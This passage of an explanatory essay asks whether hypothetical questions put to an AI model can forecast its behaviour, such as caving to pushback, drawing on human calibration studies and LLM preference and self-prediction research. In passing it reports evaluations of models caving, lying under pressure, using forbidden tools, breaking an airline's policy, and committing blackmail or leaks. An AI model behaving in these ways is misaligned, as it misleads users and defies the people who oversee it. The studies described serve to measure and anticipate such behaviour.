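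Bernheim and colleagues attribute the error to poor overlap. At least half of the respondents were willing to pay $0.25 for almost every food, but at $0.75 the share fell below half for many foods. An analyst who had seen purchases only at $0.25 therefore had almost no evidence about foods with shares below half, and had to extend the line to cover them.

The analyst's slope would have been the estimated effect divided by the stated one. In the $0.25 data, it was about 0.55 (14.7 divided by 26.6), so a 10-point drop in the share willing to pay would mean a 5.5-point drop in purchases. In the $0.75 data, which covered the full range, the slope was about 0.29. The analyst with only the cheap foods applied the steeper slope where the relation between stated willingness to pay and purchases was flatter, and so forecast far too large a fall in purchases.

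The plain question did not have this problem because its answers covered about the same range at both prices. Asking more questions did not reliably help, and all five combinations included the answers about payment.

An analyst can detect poor overlap by plotting the two sets of answers, without knowing the truth. The company could do this as soon as it had questioned the new version, and would then know which forecasts depended on extending the line. Bernheim and colleagues note that overlap is more likely when the treatment moves the answers less than other differences between settings do. The method therefore suits a mild change in training better than a drastic one, though a company might most want a warning about the drastic one.

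The snack experiment also suited the method in other ways. The people who answered hypothetical questions came from the same population as the buyers, and both the foods and the experience of paying 75 cents were familiar.

### Matching funds for small loans

The second study tested the method outside the laboratory, on a large microlending website where visitors read profiles of people who need small loans and contribute money towards those loans. Sponsors sometimes promise to match these contributions, and the website marks the profiles of matched loans. Bernheim and colleagues wanted to know how much a match speeds up fundraising in the first 24 hours. Sponsors tend to choose loans that would attract money anyway, so simply comparing matched with unmatched loans would overstate the effect of the match.

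To measure the true effect, the researchers opened their own sponsorship account in October 2019 and assigned roughly a tenth of new loans to receive a match. They compared 109 loans in this group with 982 others. The estimated effect was 1.24 (standard error 0.33) on a transformed scale much like a logarithm. If the scale is treated as a logarithm, matched loans raised money about 3.5 times as fast as the others.

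For the method itself, the researchers drew 300 profiles from the website's ordinary data, 100 with a match and 200 without. A naive comparison of the two groups gave an estimate of 2.55, or about 13 times as fast. Adjusting for the borrower's gender, region and sector increased the error by raising the estimate to 3.21.

They then recruited 833 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated 30 profiles. The researchers edited some profiles to add or remove the match, so they could collect ratings of every profile with and without it. Respondents guessed how fast each loan would raise money, and said how likely they and a typical user would be to lend $25. They also picked the ten loans they would fund. None of these questions measured the outcome on its own scale, so the researchers used the fitted relation to convert the answers to that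 scale.

| Information used in the fitted relation | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Average ratings, plus gender, region and sector | 1.04 | 0.24 |
| The same, plus squares and interactions | 1.63 | 0.25 |
| Average ratings, gender, region and sector, plus how often people gave each answer | 1.01 | 0.18 |
| All of these | 1.39 | 0.25 |

All five estimates are much closer to 1.24 than the naive comparison is, and none differs significantly from the experimental result in statistical tests. But those tests were not very demanding, because the experiment's 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.9, so an estimate could be off by half and still pass. The five estimates also differ enough that the choice between them would matter to a sponsor. An effect of 0.90 means raising money about 2.5 times as fast, and 1.63 means about 5 times as fast.

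Fewer than a quarter of the respondents said they had visited the website, so the method seems to work even when respondents differ from the people making the real choices. When the researchers filtered out respondents whose ratings correlated negatively with real fundraising, the estimates ranged from 1.25 to 1.6, depending on how strict the filter was.

The method also estimated the effect of matching on loans that sponsors already chose to match. The estimate was 0.23 in one version, less than half the effect for other loans, and 0.69 in another, about half. A smaller effect makes sense if these loans are attractive enough to raise money quickly without help. The experiment could not check either estimate, because these loans would have had a match anyway.

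For the company, the main limitation is that 100 of the 300 profiles had a real match. The analysts fitted the relation on outcomes from both states, so the loan study does not test whether the method can forecast an unseen change. The evidence for such forecasts comes from only one experiment, which the method's inventors ran on one kind of product at one pair of prices.

### Right direction, wrong size

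A much larger comparison gives a less encouraging picture of people's uncorrected answers. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) used five recent field studies, from distinct domains, of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented without removing any options. The researchers wrote four styles of hypothetical scenario for each study and ran 20 new experiments with 16,114 participants in total.

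The hypothetical scenarios almost always gave the right direction of the effect, but their estimates of its size varied widely. The researchers conclude that these estimates are too unreliable for practical uses such as cost-benefit analysis. *Prospects for using hypothetical nudges to approximate real behavior change*, an earlier abstract, adds that none of the four styles reliably reduced the error. Changing the question did not remove the bias in the snack experiment either. According to the same abstract, the scenarios seemed most accurate when the real effect was extremely small, which is little help in predicting whether an effect will be large.

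Bernheim and colleagues have a good reply to part of this. The nudge experiments compared hypothetical effects with real ones without first learning how the two relate. By that standard, the snack answers also failed, because they predicted an effect in the right direction but more than twice the real size. A fitted relation is meant to correct this kind of error, and the nudge researchers call for more work on calibrating hypothetical estimates.

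Calibration requires errors that follow a pattern, and five nudges from five domains are too few to reveal one. Borrowing the slope of 0.5 from the snack experiment would not help, because nothing suggests that people exaggerate the effect of a nudge by the same factor as that of a price. Bernheim and colleagues assume only that a relation holds within one class of decision problems, and they describe its stability across wider domains as an important unexplored question. In their 2013 paper, they cite work by List and Shogren in which hypothetical bias depended on the good and the context, so corrections learned for individuals in one setting did not transfer reliably to another.

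An analyst therefore needs real choices from many settings of the same kind, such as the 189 in the snack experiment. Someone planning one nudge in one place may have only one setting, which is not enough to fit a relation. A company is better placed because it can write test questions in as many subjects as it likes, if it is willing to pay for the measurements. But a relation fitted on how the assistant handles pushback over exam questions would still poorly predict whether it gives in to a customer who demands a refund.

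### Bias in levels and bias in effects

It is tempting to think that answers are safe to use if people choose much the same with imaginary stakes as with real ones. Jack Fitzgerald, in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, shows why this does not follow. He describes an experiment that varies both a treatment and the stakes:

Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S) + μ

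D is 1 for people who receive the treatment, S is 1 for people whose stakes are hypothetical, and μ is everything else that affects the outcome. The treatment effect is β₁ with real stakes and β₁ + β₃ with hypothetical stakes, so hypothetical stakes bias it by β₃.

Most studies of hypothetical bias compare average outcomes under hypothetical and real stakes. The difference is β₂ + E(D)β₃, where E(D) is the share of people who receive the treatment. This average bias can be zero even when β₃, the bias in the treatment effect, is large. Suppose hypothetical stakes lower purchases by 5 points among untreated people and raise them by 5 points among treated people. If half the people receive the treatment, the average bias is zero, but the hypothetical experiment overstates the treatment effect by 10 points. Conversely, if hypothetical stakes raise every answer by 20 points, the average bias is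 large but the treatment effect is unaffected.

Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both a treatment and whether the stakes were real or hypothetical. In one, people divided five euros with a stranger, and the treatment was whether the money started in the divider's own envelope or the stranger's. Hypothetical stakes made people give away over 9 percentage points more of the money. They biased the estimated effect of the treatment by even more, in the opposite direction, but the estimate of this second bias was very imprecise.

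In the second experiment, people chose whether to buy yogurt, some of them in a virtual-reality supermarket. Hypothetical stakes raised purchases by 18 points. They biased the estimated effect of virtual reality by less than a third of that, and this bias was not statistically distinguishable from zero or from 18 points.

The third experiment was about anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. Hypothetical stakes raised the answers by about 6 points on a scale of 100. The bias in the anchoring effect was 99.7% smaller, but much of the difference comes from the units, since the anchoring effect is the change in the answer for each one-point change in the anchor.

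None of the three experiments produced a bias in the treatment effect that was both large and precisely measured, so these results do not establish that hypothetical stakes often distort treatment effects badly. The algebra supports the argument better than the data do, because it shows that a small average bias does not guarantee a small bias in the treatment effect.

In the snack experiment, stated purchase rates were too high by about 11 points at the lower price (39% against an actual 28%) and by about 3 points at the higher price (23% against 20%). The average bias was therefore +7 points, while the bias in the effect of price was larger and in the opposite direction, at −8.4 points. Subtracting 7 points from both stated rates would still have given a forecast price effect of −15.9 points.

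Bernheim and colleagues can reply that their method never relied on equal bias at both prices. The bias was larger at the lower price because the stated rates were higher there, and a line with a slope of 0.5 corrects for that. With the plain question, a line fitted only on purchases at $0.75 gave −8.2, one fitted only on purchases at $0.25 gave −8.4, and the two slopes were nearly identical. This is better evidence than the lack of a significant difference between the two lines, which would be weak support by itself. Fitzgerald warns against treating an insignificant difference as a negligible one, and the same warning applies to the tests in the loan study.

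An analyst cannot assume that a relation between stated and real choices found under one treatment will hold under another. Fitzgerald points out that different treatments are likely to bias the same outcome by different amounts, so there is no single correction for each outcome. For example, a stable relation between stated and real snack purchases at two prices does not show that the relation would hold if the packet carried a health warning. The warning might change what people are willing to admit to buying more than it changes what they buy. To find out, an analyst would need data on stated and real purchases both with and without the warning.

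## Measuring a model's answers and its choices

In the snack experiment, answers were easy to tell from choices because only the people making real choices might have to pay. A language model doesn't spend money or eat snacks, so the researcher has to decide what counts as an answer and what counts as a choice. Depending on those decisions, the measured agreement between the two can range from strong to nonexistent.

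### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model for a rate directly, as in the caving examples. This rate is on the same scale as the observed choice and can rise or fall after training. But a model may give the same number for everything, as Llama-3.3-70B did.

A rating may vary more. *Value Leakage* (2026) has a model score activities from 0 to 100 under several prompt wordings, including one about how much it would enjoy the activity and another about an imagined free day. Averaging over the wordings keeps the result from depending on any one of them. A rating of 70 is not itself a rate, but a fitted relation can convert it to one, as it did with the ratings in the loan study.

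Many researchers prefer forced choices, in which the model has to pick one of two options. They turn the wins and losses into scores. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, an option that is ahead by *d* points wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Such scores can summarise a model's choices very well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted similar scores to seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The scores predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back. The blog post *brief explorations in llm value rankings* had less even results with scores for 3,302 values, which came from models' replies to chat questions. Accuracy on held-back contests ran from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, where guessing would give 50%.

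A model can also rank all the options in one reply. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with forced choices. Five models ranked 36 possible recipients of donations, and also chose between them in pairs. The two orderings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, so one long reply gave nearly the same order as thousands of short ones. However, the models could not handle the full set of 72 recipients in a single list.

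Rankings don't measure the overall level of a behaviour, as direct rates do. The average rank of 16 items is always 8.5. If training made the assistant more likely to cave in every subject, a ranking of subjects by how easily it caves could stay the same, and step 2 of the method would forecast no change. Elo scores have the same problem, because only the differences between them are meaningful. The company could use either format to find subjects that had moved relative to the others, but it would need a rate to forecast the overall level.

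### Letting the model abstain

A forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no clear preference. *Mind the Gap* tested how much this matters across 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity.

To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked the models which of two values should take priority when they conflict. They asked about every pair in both orders and in five wordings. To measure revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a role for the model, such as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Another model had already listed the values behind each action. Choosing an action counted as a win for its values and a loss for the values behind the alternative. The researchers used these wins and losses to calculate Elo scores, then ranked the values by score. They measured agreement as the correlation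 between the stated and revealed ranks.

The researchers did this with three combinations of formats. In the open format, the model could also reply that the options were equal or that it depends, and they left those neutral replies out of the rankings.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
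| Open | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Open | Open | Near zero or negative for many models |

In the open format, between 48.2% and 100% of a model's stated preferences were neutral. When a model has to choose, its weak leanings count as much in the ranking as its strong ones. The open format removes the weak leanings, which explains the improvement in the second row. In the dilemmas, allowing neutral replies removed most of the data. Versions of one small Mistral model gave a neutral reply to nearly every dilemma, so the few remaining choices provided little evidence of its priorities.

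A correlation computed from sixteen values is imprecise. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.6 for a correlation of 0.2, and from about 0.3 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.7. The change in Llama-3.1-405B alone could therefore be partly chance, but a rise across many models is harder to attribute to chance. The link between capability and agreement also depended on the format. Among the 16 models with a score on a common capability index, more capable models showed better agreement only in the second combination.

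The company can apply one lesson directly by offering "it depends" as an answer to its questions. Measuring choices is harder, because the test format should match what happens in use. When a user objects to an answer, the assistant can stand by it, give in, or reply that both views have merit, rather than picking from two options supplied by the user.

Dropping the hedged replies can hide a large change. Suppose the old version hedges in 60% of trials, caves in 20% and holds firm in 20%, while the new version hedges in 20%, caves in 40% and holds firm in 40%. Among decisive replies, the caving rate is 50% for both versions, but users would see the new version cave twice as often. Counting hedging as a separate outcome with its own forecast is safer. *Mind the Gap* also recommends modelling neutral replies explicitly instead of discarding them.

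### What makes a choice real

The dilemmas in *Mind the Gap* measure revealed preferences only in a loose sense, because the model's replies don't affect a real clinical trial. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) use the term the same way in *Alignment Revisited*. They wrote 23 general questions, rephrased each one ten times, and compared the model's answers with its choices in concrete scenarios. One general question asks whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenarios, the model controls a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one or two other people.

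For each question, Gu and colleagues compared how often a model favoured a principle in general with how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. The average gap was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's choices in the scenarios completely reversed its general preference. The researchers had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, even though the prompts told it to choose.

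Some of these gaps come from the questions. GPT-4.1 agreed that one life may be sacrificed for five, then declined to swerve into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but the model had never endorsed killing two. Another general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, but in its scenario the model must call a nurse who walks into a room "she" or "he", with no neutral option. A gap also doesn't mean that the answers are useless for forecasting, as the snack experiment showed. To judge the answers as predictors, Gu and colleagues would have had to check whether stronger endorsement of a principle, compared across models or across questions, went with acting on it more in the scenarios.

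*AI Revealed Preferences* objects that Gu and colleagues' scenarios are hypothetical and that the model had no reason to think they were real. By the definitions used here, Gu and colleagues compared two kinds of hypothetical answer, one abstract and one detailed. *AI Revealed Preferences* required 20 models from ten providers to carry out the tasks they chose. Each model wrote "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply and then began the chosen task.

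In one experiment, models chose between a shorter version of a task and a longer one with twice as many items. Three tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Each model made 900 choices. When tedious and creative tasks were equally long, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference grew with capability.

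In a second experiment, models chose between questions in 900 Quora-style pairs. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, with an average penalty of 310 Elo points, which means they chose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. A company worried that its assistant is too agreeable would miss this tendency if it only measured how often the assistant caves.

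The third experiment used 720 pairs of professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark built from the work of 44 occupations. Models tended to favour technical and scientific work over real estate. They agreed with each other less about the tasks than about the questions. The median correlation between two models' preferences was 0.53 across industry sectors and 0.79 across types of question. A cross-model baseline would therefore be harder to beat for the questions.

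The researchers compare their design to experiments that pay people according to their choices, but the comparison is only partly convincing. A person who picks the longer task has to spend the afternoon on it, and knows from experience what that is like. A model writes its letter before doing any of the work, so the work can affect the choice only through the information in the prompt. In the GDPval experiment, for example, the researchers cut every reply off after 300 tokens (words or parts of words) to save money, and the models chose without being told that they would never finish. All three experiments required the work, so they can't show how much the requirement changed the choices. A direct test would offer the same pairs to the same models with and without the requirement, as the snack experiment compared real and hypothetical purchases.

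A forecaster can use a simpler standard. A choice is real enough if it is the behaviour the company wants to predict and occurs in a conversation like those its users have. Caving easily meets the first condition, because a reply that abandons a correct answer is itself the harm. Whether it meets the second depends on how realistic the test is and whether the model recognises it as a test.

### Which preferences predicted which behaviour

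Slama and colleagues measured each model's preferences by forcing it to choose among 72 recipients of donations. They then looked for signs of those preferences in separate conversations that never mentioned the preferences. The behaviours they examined ranged from giving advice about the same recipients to doing work that would supposedly earn the recipients money.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's stated preferences |
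|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to give to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | 0.57 to 0.83, with more refusals for less-preferred recipients |
| Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions | 0.64 and 0.55 in two models, weakly negative in one, no clear relation in two |
| Success on GAIA and Cybench, two sets of agentic tasks | No significant difference in any model |

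The very high correlations for advice are less surprising than they look, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. Models also often refused to give advice, so Slama and colleagues made replies start with a statement of compliance and retried up to 100 times. An ordinary user would have met more refusals. Slama and colleagues measured refusals in a separate run without the forced opening, and found that they also carried information about preferences. *Mind the Gap* lost this kind of information by excluding neutral replies.

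The BoolQ result shows why a correlation alone is not enough for a forecast. Each prompt promised that a correct answer would help the user win money for a named recipient. In one model, accuracy had a correlation of 0.64 with preference, but it rose only from 88.9% to 89.5% between the least and most preferred recipients. With 9,427 questions per recipient, even tiny differences in accuracy can produce a strong correlation. The correlation measures how consistently accuracy rose with preference, while the slope of the fitted line measures how much it rose, which here was almost nothing.

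The lack of an effect on the agentic tasks is weak evidence. Slama and colleagues compared each model's five favourite recipients with its five least favourite, which gave 1,325 runs per group on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. If the runs were independent and half of them succeeded, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points on GAIA and 7 on Cybench. The tests would not detect an effect as small as the one on BoolQ, and the researchers describe them as underpowered. *Value Leakage* reports that models' persistence in an agentic task did depend on who would receive the donation. Persistence may be a more sensitive measure than success, since giving up sooner on tasks a model would have failed anyway doesn't change its success rate.

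Zhou and Ackerman ran a stronger test of effort. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Three other models then judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work for a highly preferred outcome beat work for a dispreferred one 51.2% of the time (interval 48.7% to 53.6%). When the researchers instead added a plain appeal to do well, the work won 76.8% of the time. This suggests that the judges could detect better work, and that the scores that had predicted 94.4% of held-back choices predicted almost nothing about effort.

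In these studies, a model's answers predict behaviour that resembles what the question describes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit in three social dilemmas, games in which a player's own gain competes with the common good. When asked about their preferences, models expressed more concern for others and the environment than they showed in play. This gives the company another reason to show the assistant the actual objections rather than ask how much it values honesty.

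A choice can depend on a model's beliefs as well as its preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether patients were ill and separately asked how likely the illness was. A model that diagnoses an illness it considers only 20% likely must be treating a missed case as at least four times as bad as a false alarm. At 50%, the same diagnosis would imply no such imbalance. Yamin and colleagues used the decisions and probabilities to work out the relative severity of the two errors that best explained each model's choices. All the models were poor at describing how they weighed the errors when asked.

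An assistant may likewise give in because it highly values agreement, or because the objection made it less confident in its answer. Asking only about its wish to please would miss a loss of confidence, so the company should ask about both.

### Order effects

Many models favour an option because of its position in the prompt. On the professional tasks in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever task came first by 964 Elo points, or odds of about 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second task by 639 points. The bias can also vary within a model. DeepSeek V3 strongly favoured the second of two questions but had no clear bias between tasks. Models that reason before they answer had smaller biases, averaging 101 points on the professional tasks, against 417 for models that don't.

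The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders, or in random order, and average the results. This stops the bias from favouring any particular option, but it also pushes every rate towards 50%. Suppose a model picks the first option in 80% of trials regardless of content, and picks the option it prefers in the other 20%. The preferred option then wins every time it comes first and 20% of the time it comes second. Its average is 60%, which makes a complete preference look slight.

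A fitted relation can correct for this compression only if the compression stays the same. If training taught the model to process both options before answering, and position bias fell from 80% of trials to 20%, the measured preference would rise from 60% to 90% although the actual preference had not changed. The company can avoid this error by estimating the position bias separately for each version, as *AI Revealed Preferences* did for each model, and removing it before fitting the line.

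### How many trials

A setting called temperature controls how much a model's replies vary from one conversation to the next. *Mind the Gap* turned the randomness off by setting temperature to zero, which makes rankings repeatable but hides the difference between a model that leans 51 to 49 and one that leans 99 to 1. Slama and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and asked repeatedly. The company needs to know how often the model gives each reply, so it should sample at the temperature its product uses.

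When a model answers with a single letter, a researcher who can see its output probabilities doesn't need to sample answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats one output token as a revealed preference and ranks the options by the scores the model gives to the permitted tokens. This method doesn't work for measuring caving, because a model can hold its position at the start of a reply and abandon it in the last sentence.

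Measuring yes/no answers from too few conversations makes the fitted line much too flat. In the invented table of five subjects, suppose that the answer of 0.20 for history means the old version replies "yes, I would cave" in 20% of conversations. A rate measured from only five conversations would typically be off by about 18 points. Across many subjects with the same spread of true answers, five conversations per subject would give an expected slope of about 0.25 instead of 0.8. The training lowered the average answer by 10 points, so the company would forecast an improvement of 2.5 points instead of the correct 8. With 100 conversations per subject, the expected slope would be about 0.72.

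Too few trials also make the relation look weaker than it is. The answers and caving rates in that table correlate at 0.98. If each were estimated from five trials, the expected correlation would be only about 0.23, and a reader might conclude that the answers were useless for predicting caving. With 100 trials for each, it would be about 0.84. Researchers use the term "noise ceiling" for the limit that such noise sets on a correlation.

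Five repetitions of each pairing were enough for Slama and colleagues because they compared each recipient with 71 others, which gave 355 comparisons per recipient. The company can't pool its caving tests this way, so each subject needs its own trials.

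## Whether the answers are about the model that gives them

Suppose the company has measured both quantities carefully, and its assistant's answers rise and fall with its caving rate across subjects. The answers may reflect something about the assistant's own behaviour, or they may only reflect which subjects make assistants in general cave. If this assistant is typical, both explanations would produce the same pattern in the old version's data. The difference matters once the company retrains, because training changes this assistant and leaves others as they were.

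Researchers separate these explanations by comparing the model with an outsider given the same information. If the model predicts its own behaviour better than the outsider does, it may have *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that the outsider lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model's self-report should be called introspection only if it passes this test.

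### Models trained to predict themselves

The main positive result comes from *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024). They gave a model a prompt and recorded a simple property of its reply, such as the second character or whether it chose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then put the prompt inside a hypothetical question that asked for this property. Asking for the reply itself would have been too easy, because the model could ignore the hypothetical wording and just answer the prompt.

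They fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 such questions with the correct answers, then tested it on kinds of prompt not included in the training. The model had to answer without first reasoning in writing. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the training examples were the only useful information, the second model should have predicted the first about as well as the first predicted itself.

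Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's replies correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own replies correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More data did not close the gap. In a separate run, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

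When the company questions a retrained assistant, it needs the answers to reflect the assistant's new behaviour, and a further experiment tested something close to this. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among them. The training also changed how GPT-4o replied to other prompts. On prompts where its reply had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The answers had partly followed the change in behaviour, although nobody had trained the model on new answers.

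However, the models lost their ability to predict their own behaviour when this second round of training used more examples. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction questions would help them keep more of that ability. A commercial training run would normally use far more than 1,000 examples, so the company could not assume that the ability would survive.

The result also depends on the first round of training. Before it, GPT-4o correctly predicted its own behaviour 32.6% of the time, and the models generally did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. Without this training, models refused about half the hypothetical questions. Even trained models could not predict whether a film review they wrote would be positive, or what they would name a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model internally simulates the start of its reply and uses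 that simulation to work out the property it was asked about. This could work for a single word but not for a whole story. They acknowledge that for short replies it is simpler to run the model than to ask it what it would do.

One of their negative results concerns almost exactly the behaviour that worries the company. They trained Llama to predict whether it would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time, against 50% for the simple baseline. GPT-4o, trained on the same record of Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama's changes of answer were therefore fairly predictable, but Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting them.

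Later work disagrees about how to interpret the positive result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that a model is simply most similar to itself. The paper itself argues that models do predict themselves better, because each has access to the abstractions it has learned, but that this does not show any awareness of how they process a prompt. If the objection is right, an assistant might predict a lightly retrained version of itself nearly as well as that version predicts itself, because the two are so similar.

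Two newer experiments have conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar comparison between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions about how each model's behaviour would change if the circumstances changed. Training on the questions improved the predictions, but each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its answers help other models predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families do, even when those models are stronger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this research and calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

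### Nine evaluations of ordinary assistants

The company's assistant has probably had no training in predicting itself. Blandfort and Pawar tested models without such training. They used nine models from six laboratories and ran three of them, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave twelve entries. Their nine evaluations covered behaviour such as caving, demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking an airline's policy when a customer insists.

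Each evaluation contained many settings. Blandfort and Pawar measured each model's rate in every setting, then tried fifteen ways of predicting those rates. For each model and evaluation, they calculated the correlation between a method's predictions and the measured rates across the settings, then averaged these correlations to get the method's score. A method that gave the same prediction for every setting scored zero.

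Blandfort and Pawar estimated the noise ceiling by simulating pairs of repeated measurements from each model's rates and numbers of trials. The correlation within these pairs is the reliability of the measurement, and its square root is the ceiling. For example, a reliability of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 0.9, so a method with a correlation of 0.45 would reach half the highest possible correlation.

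They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because the reliability was below 0.5 or the model behaved identically in every setting. In nine of the 15, the model did not show the behaviour in any test setting, so there were no differences to predict.

They also guarded against choosing methods that happened to fit the data. They chose the wording of each method using only some of the settings. For the rest, the frozen test split, they wrote down what they expected to find and scored the results only once. Of thirteen expectations, nine held, one held partly and three failed. When choosing the wording, they left out one evaluation entirely, which covered blackmail and similar extreme acts.

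| Basis of the prediction | Mean correlation, all evaluations | Median share of the noise ceiling | Correlation for caving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Model's own answer, after seeing its measured rates in other settings | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's answer, after seeing the same rates | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Model's own answer, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
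| Model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same items | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same items | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Cross-model baseline: average of other models' measured rates | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

When the model was given only a description of the situation, its answers were almost useless, even for caving, where the correlation was 0.03. Showing it the actual question and objection raised that correlation to 0.37. In a separate check, adding a fuller account of how the test works, but not the test items themselves, did not help.

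Asking the model about itself did not detectably improve the predictions. With the items in view, its answers about itself correlated with its behaviour slightly less than its answers about AI agents in general did (paired difference −0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.03). Models also predicted their own behaviour from their own record no better than they predicted another model's behaviour from that model's record.

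Observing a model in imitation scenarios was not an easy substitute for asking it questions. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from the descriptions, then measured what each model did in them. This was their most expensive method, and its mean correlation was only 0.14, though it reached 0.56 on the blackmail evaluation. On that evaluation, scenarios written from a brief description worked better than those modelled on the exact items, which copied the originals' format but rarely recreated their pressure.

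### Whose behaviour the answers fit

The 0.35 for other models' answers is not strong evidence against self-knowledge, because an average of several forecasts often beats a single forecast as individual errors cancel. For a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers about itself, given with the items in view, with the measured behaviour of every model. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with that of other models. The gap would be wider if the answers reflected much self-knowledge.

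How much this says about self-knowledge depends on how much models differ. If all models find the same subjects hard, a model can know itself perfectly and still give the same answers as everyone else. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of measurable variation that is specific to one model as

1 − (r_pool / c)²

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the cross-model baseline, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If the correlation is 0.67, as it was on average for caving, and the ceiling is 0.9 (an invented figure), the share is about 0.45. The estimate is an upper limit on what a model could report about itself, and it depends on which other models are in the comparison.

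| Behaviour | Own answer, items in view | Answer about AI agents in general, items in view | Cross-model baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy on exam questions | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Caving to pushback | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
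| Handing a customer over to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Demographic bias | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Breaking an airline's policy | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Only about 4% of the measurable variation in exam accuracy was specific to one model, so the lack of a self-advantage there is weak evidence against self-knowledge. For breaking the airline's policy, the share was about 97% and the baseline failed completely, which left a lot of room for self-knowledge to improve predictions. But that test had only seven settings per model, and the models saw only the opening of a long conversation. Demographic bias is a better test because models differed a lot, each had 33 settings, and the items contained everything relevant to the decision. There, a model's answers about itself and its answers about AI agents in general both correlated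 with its behaviour at 0.26.

There are small signs that a model's own answers contain information the baseline lacks. After accounting for the baseline, a model's answers about caving still correlated with its behaviour at 0.21 (interval 0.06 to 0.35). Blandfort and Pawar had not predicted this result. It need not come from self-knowledge, because a model's answers may reflect something about an item that would matter for any assistant but that the average of these particular models does not capture.

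Larger models did not clearly do better. On four evaluations without long interactions, the correlation for plain self-reports was 0.02 higher among the three largest models than among the six smaller ones (interval −0.12 to 0.17), so the data are compatible with a useful improvement or none. When the models were shown the evaluation items, the correlation was 0.36 for the larger models and 0.32 for the smaller ones, but the larger models' correlation was just as high when the question was about AI agents in general. The models did little or no reasoning before answering, and longer reasoning might give different results.

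### Flattering answers

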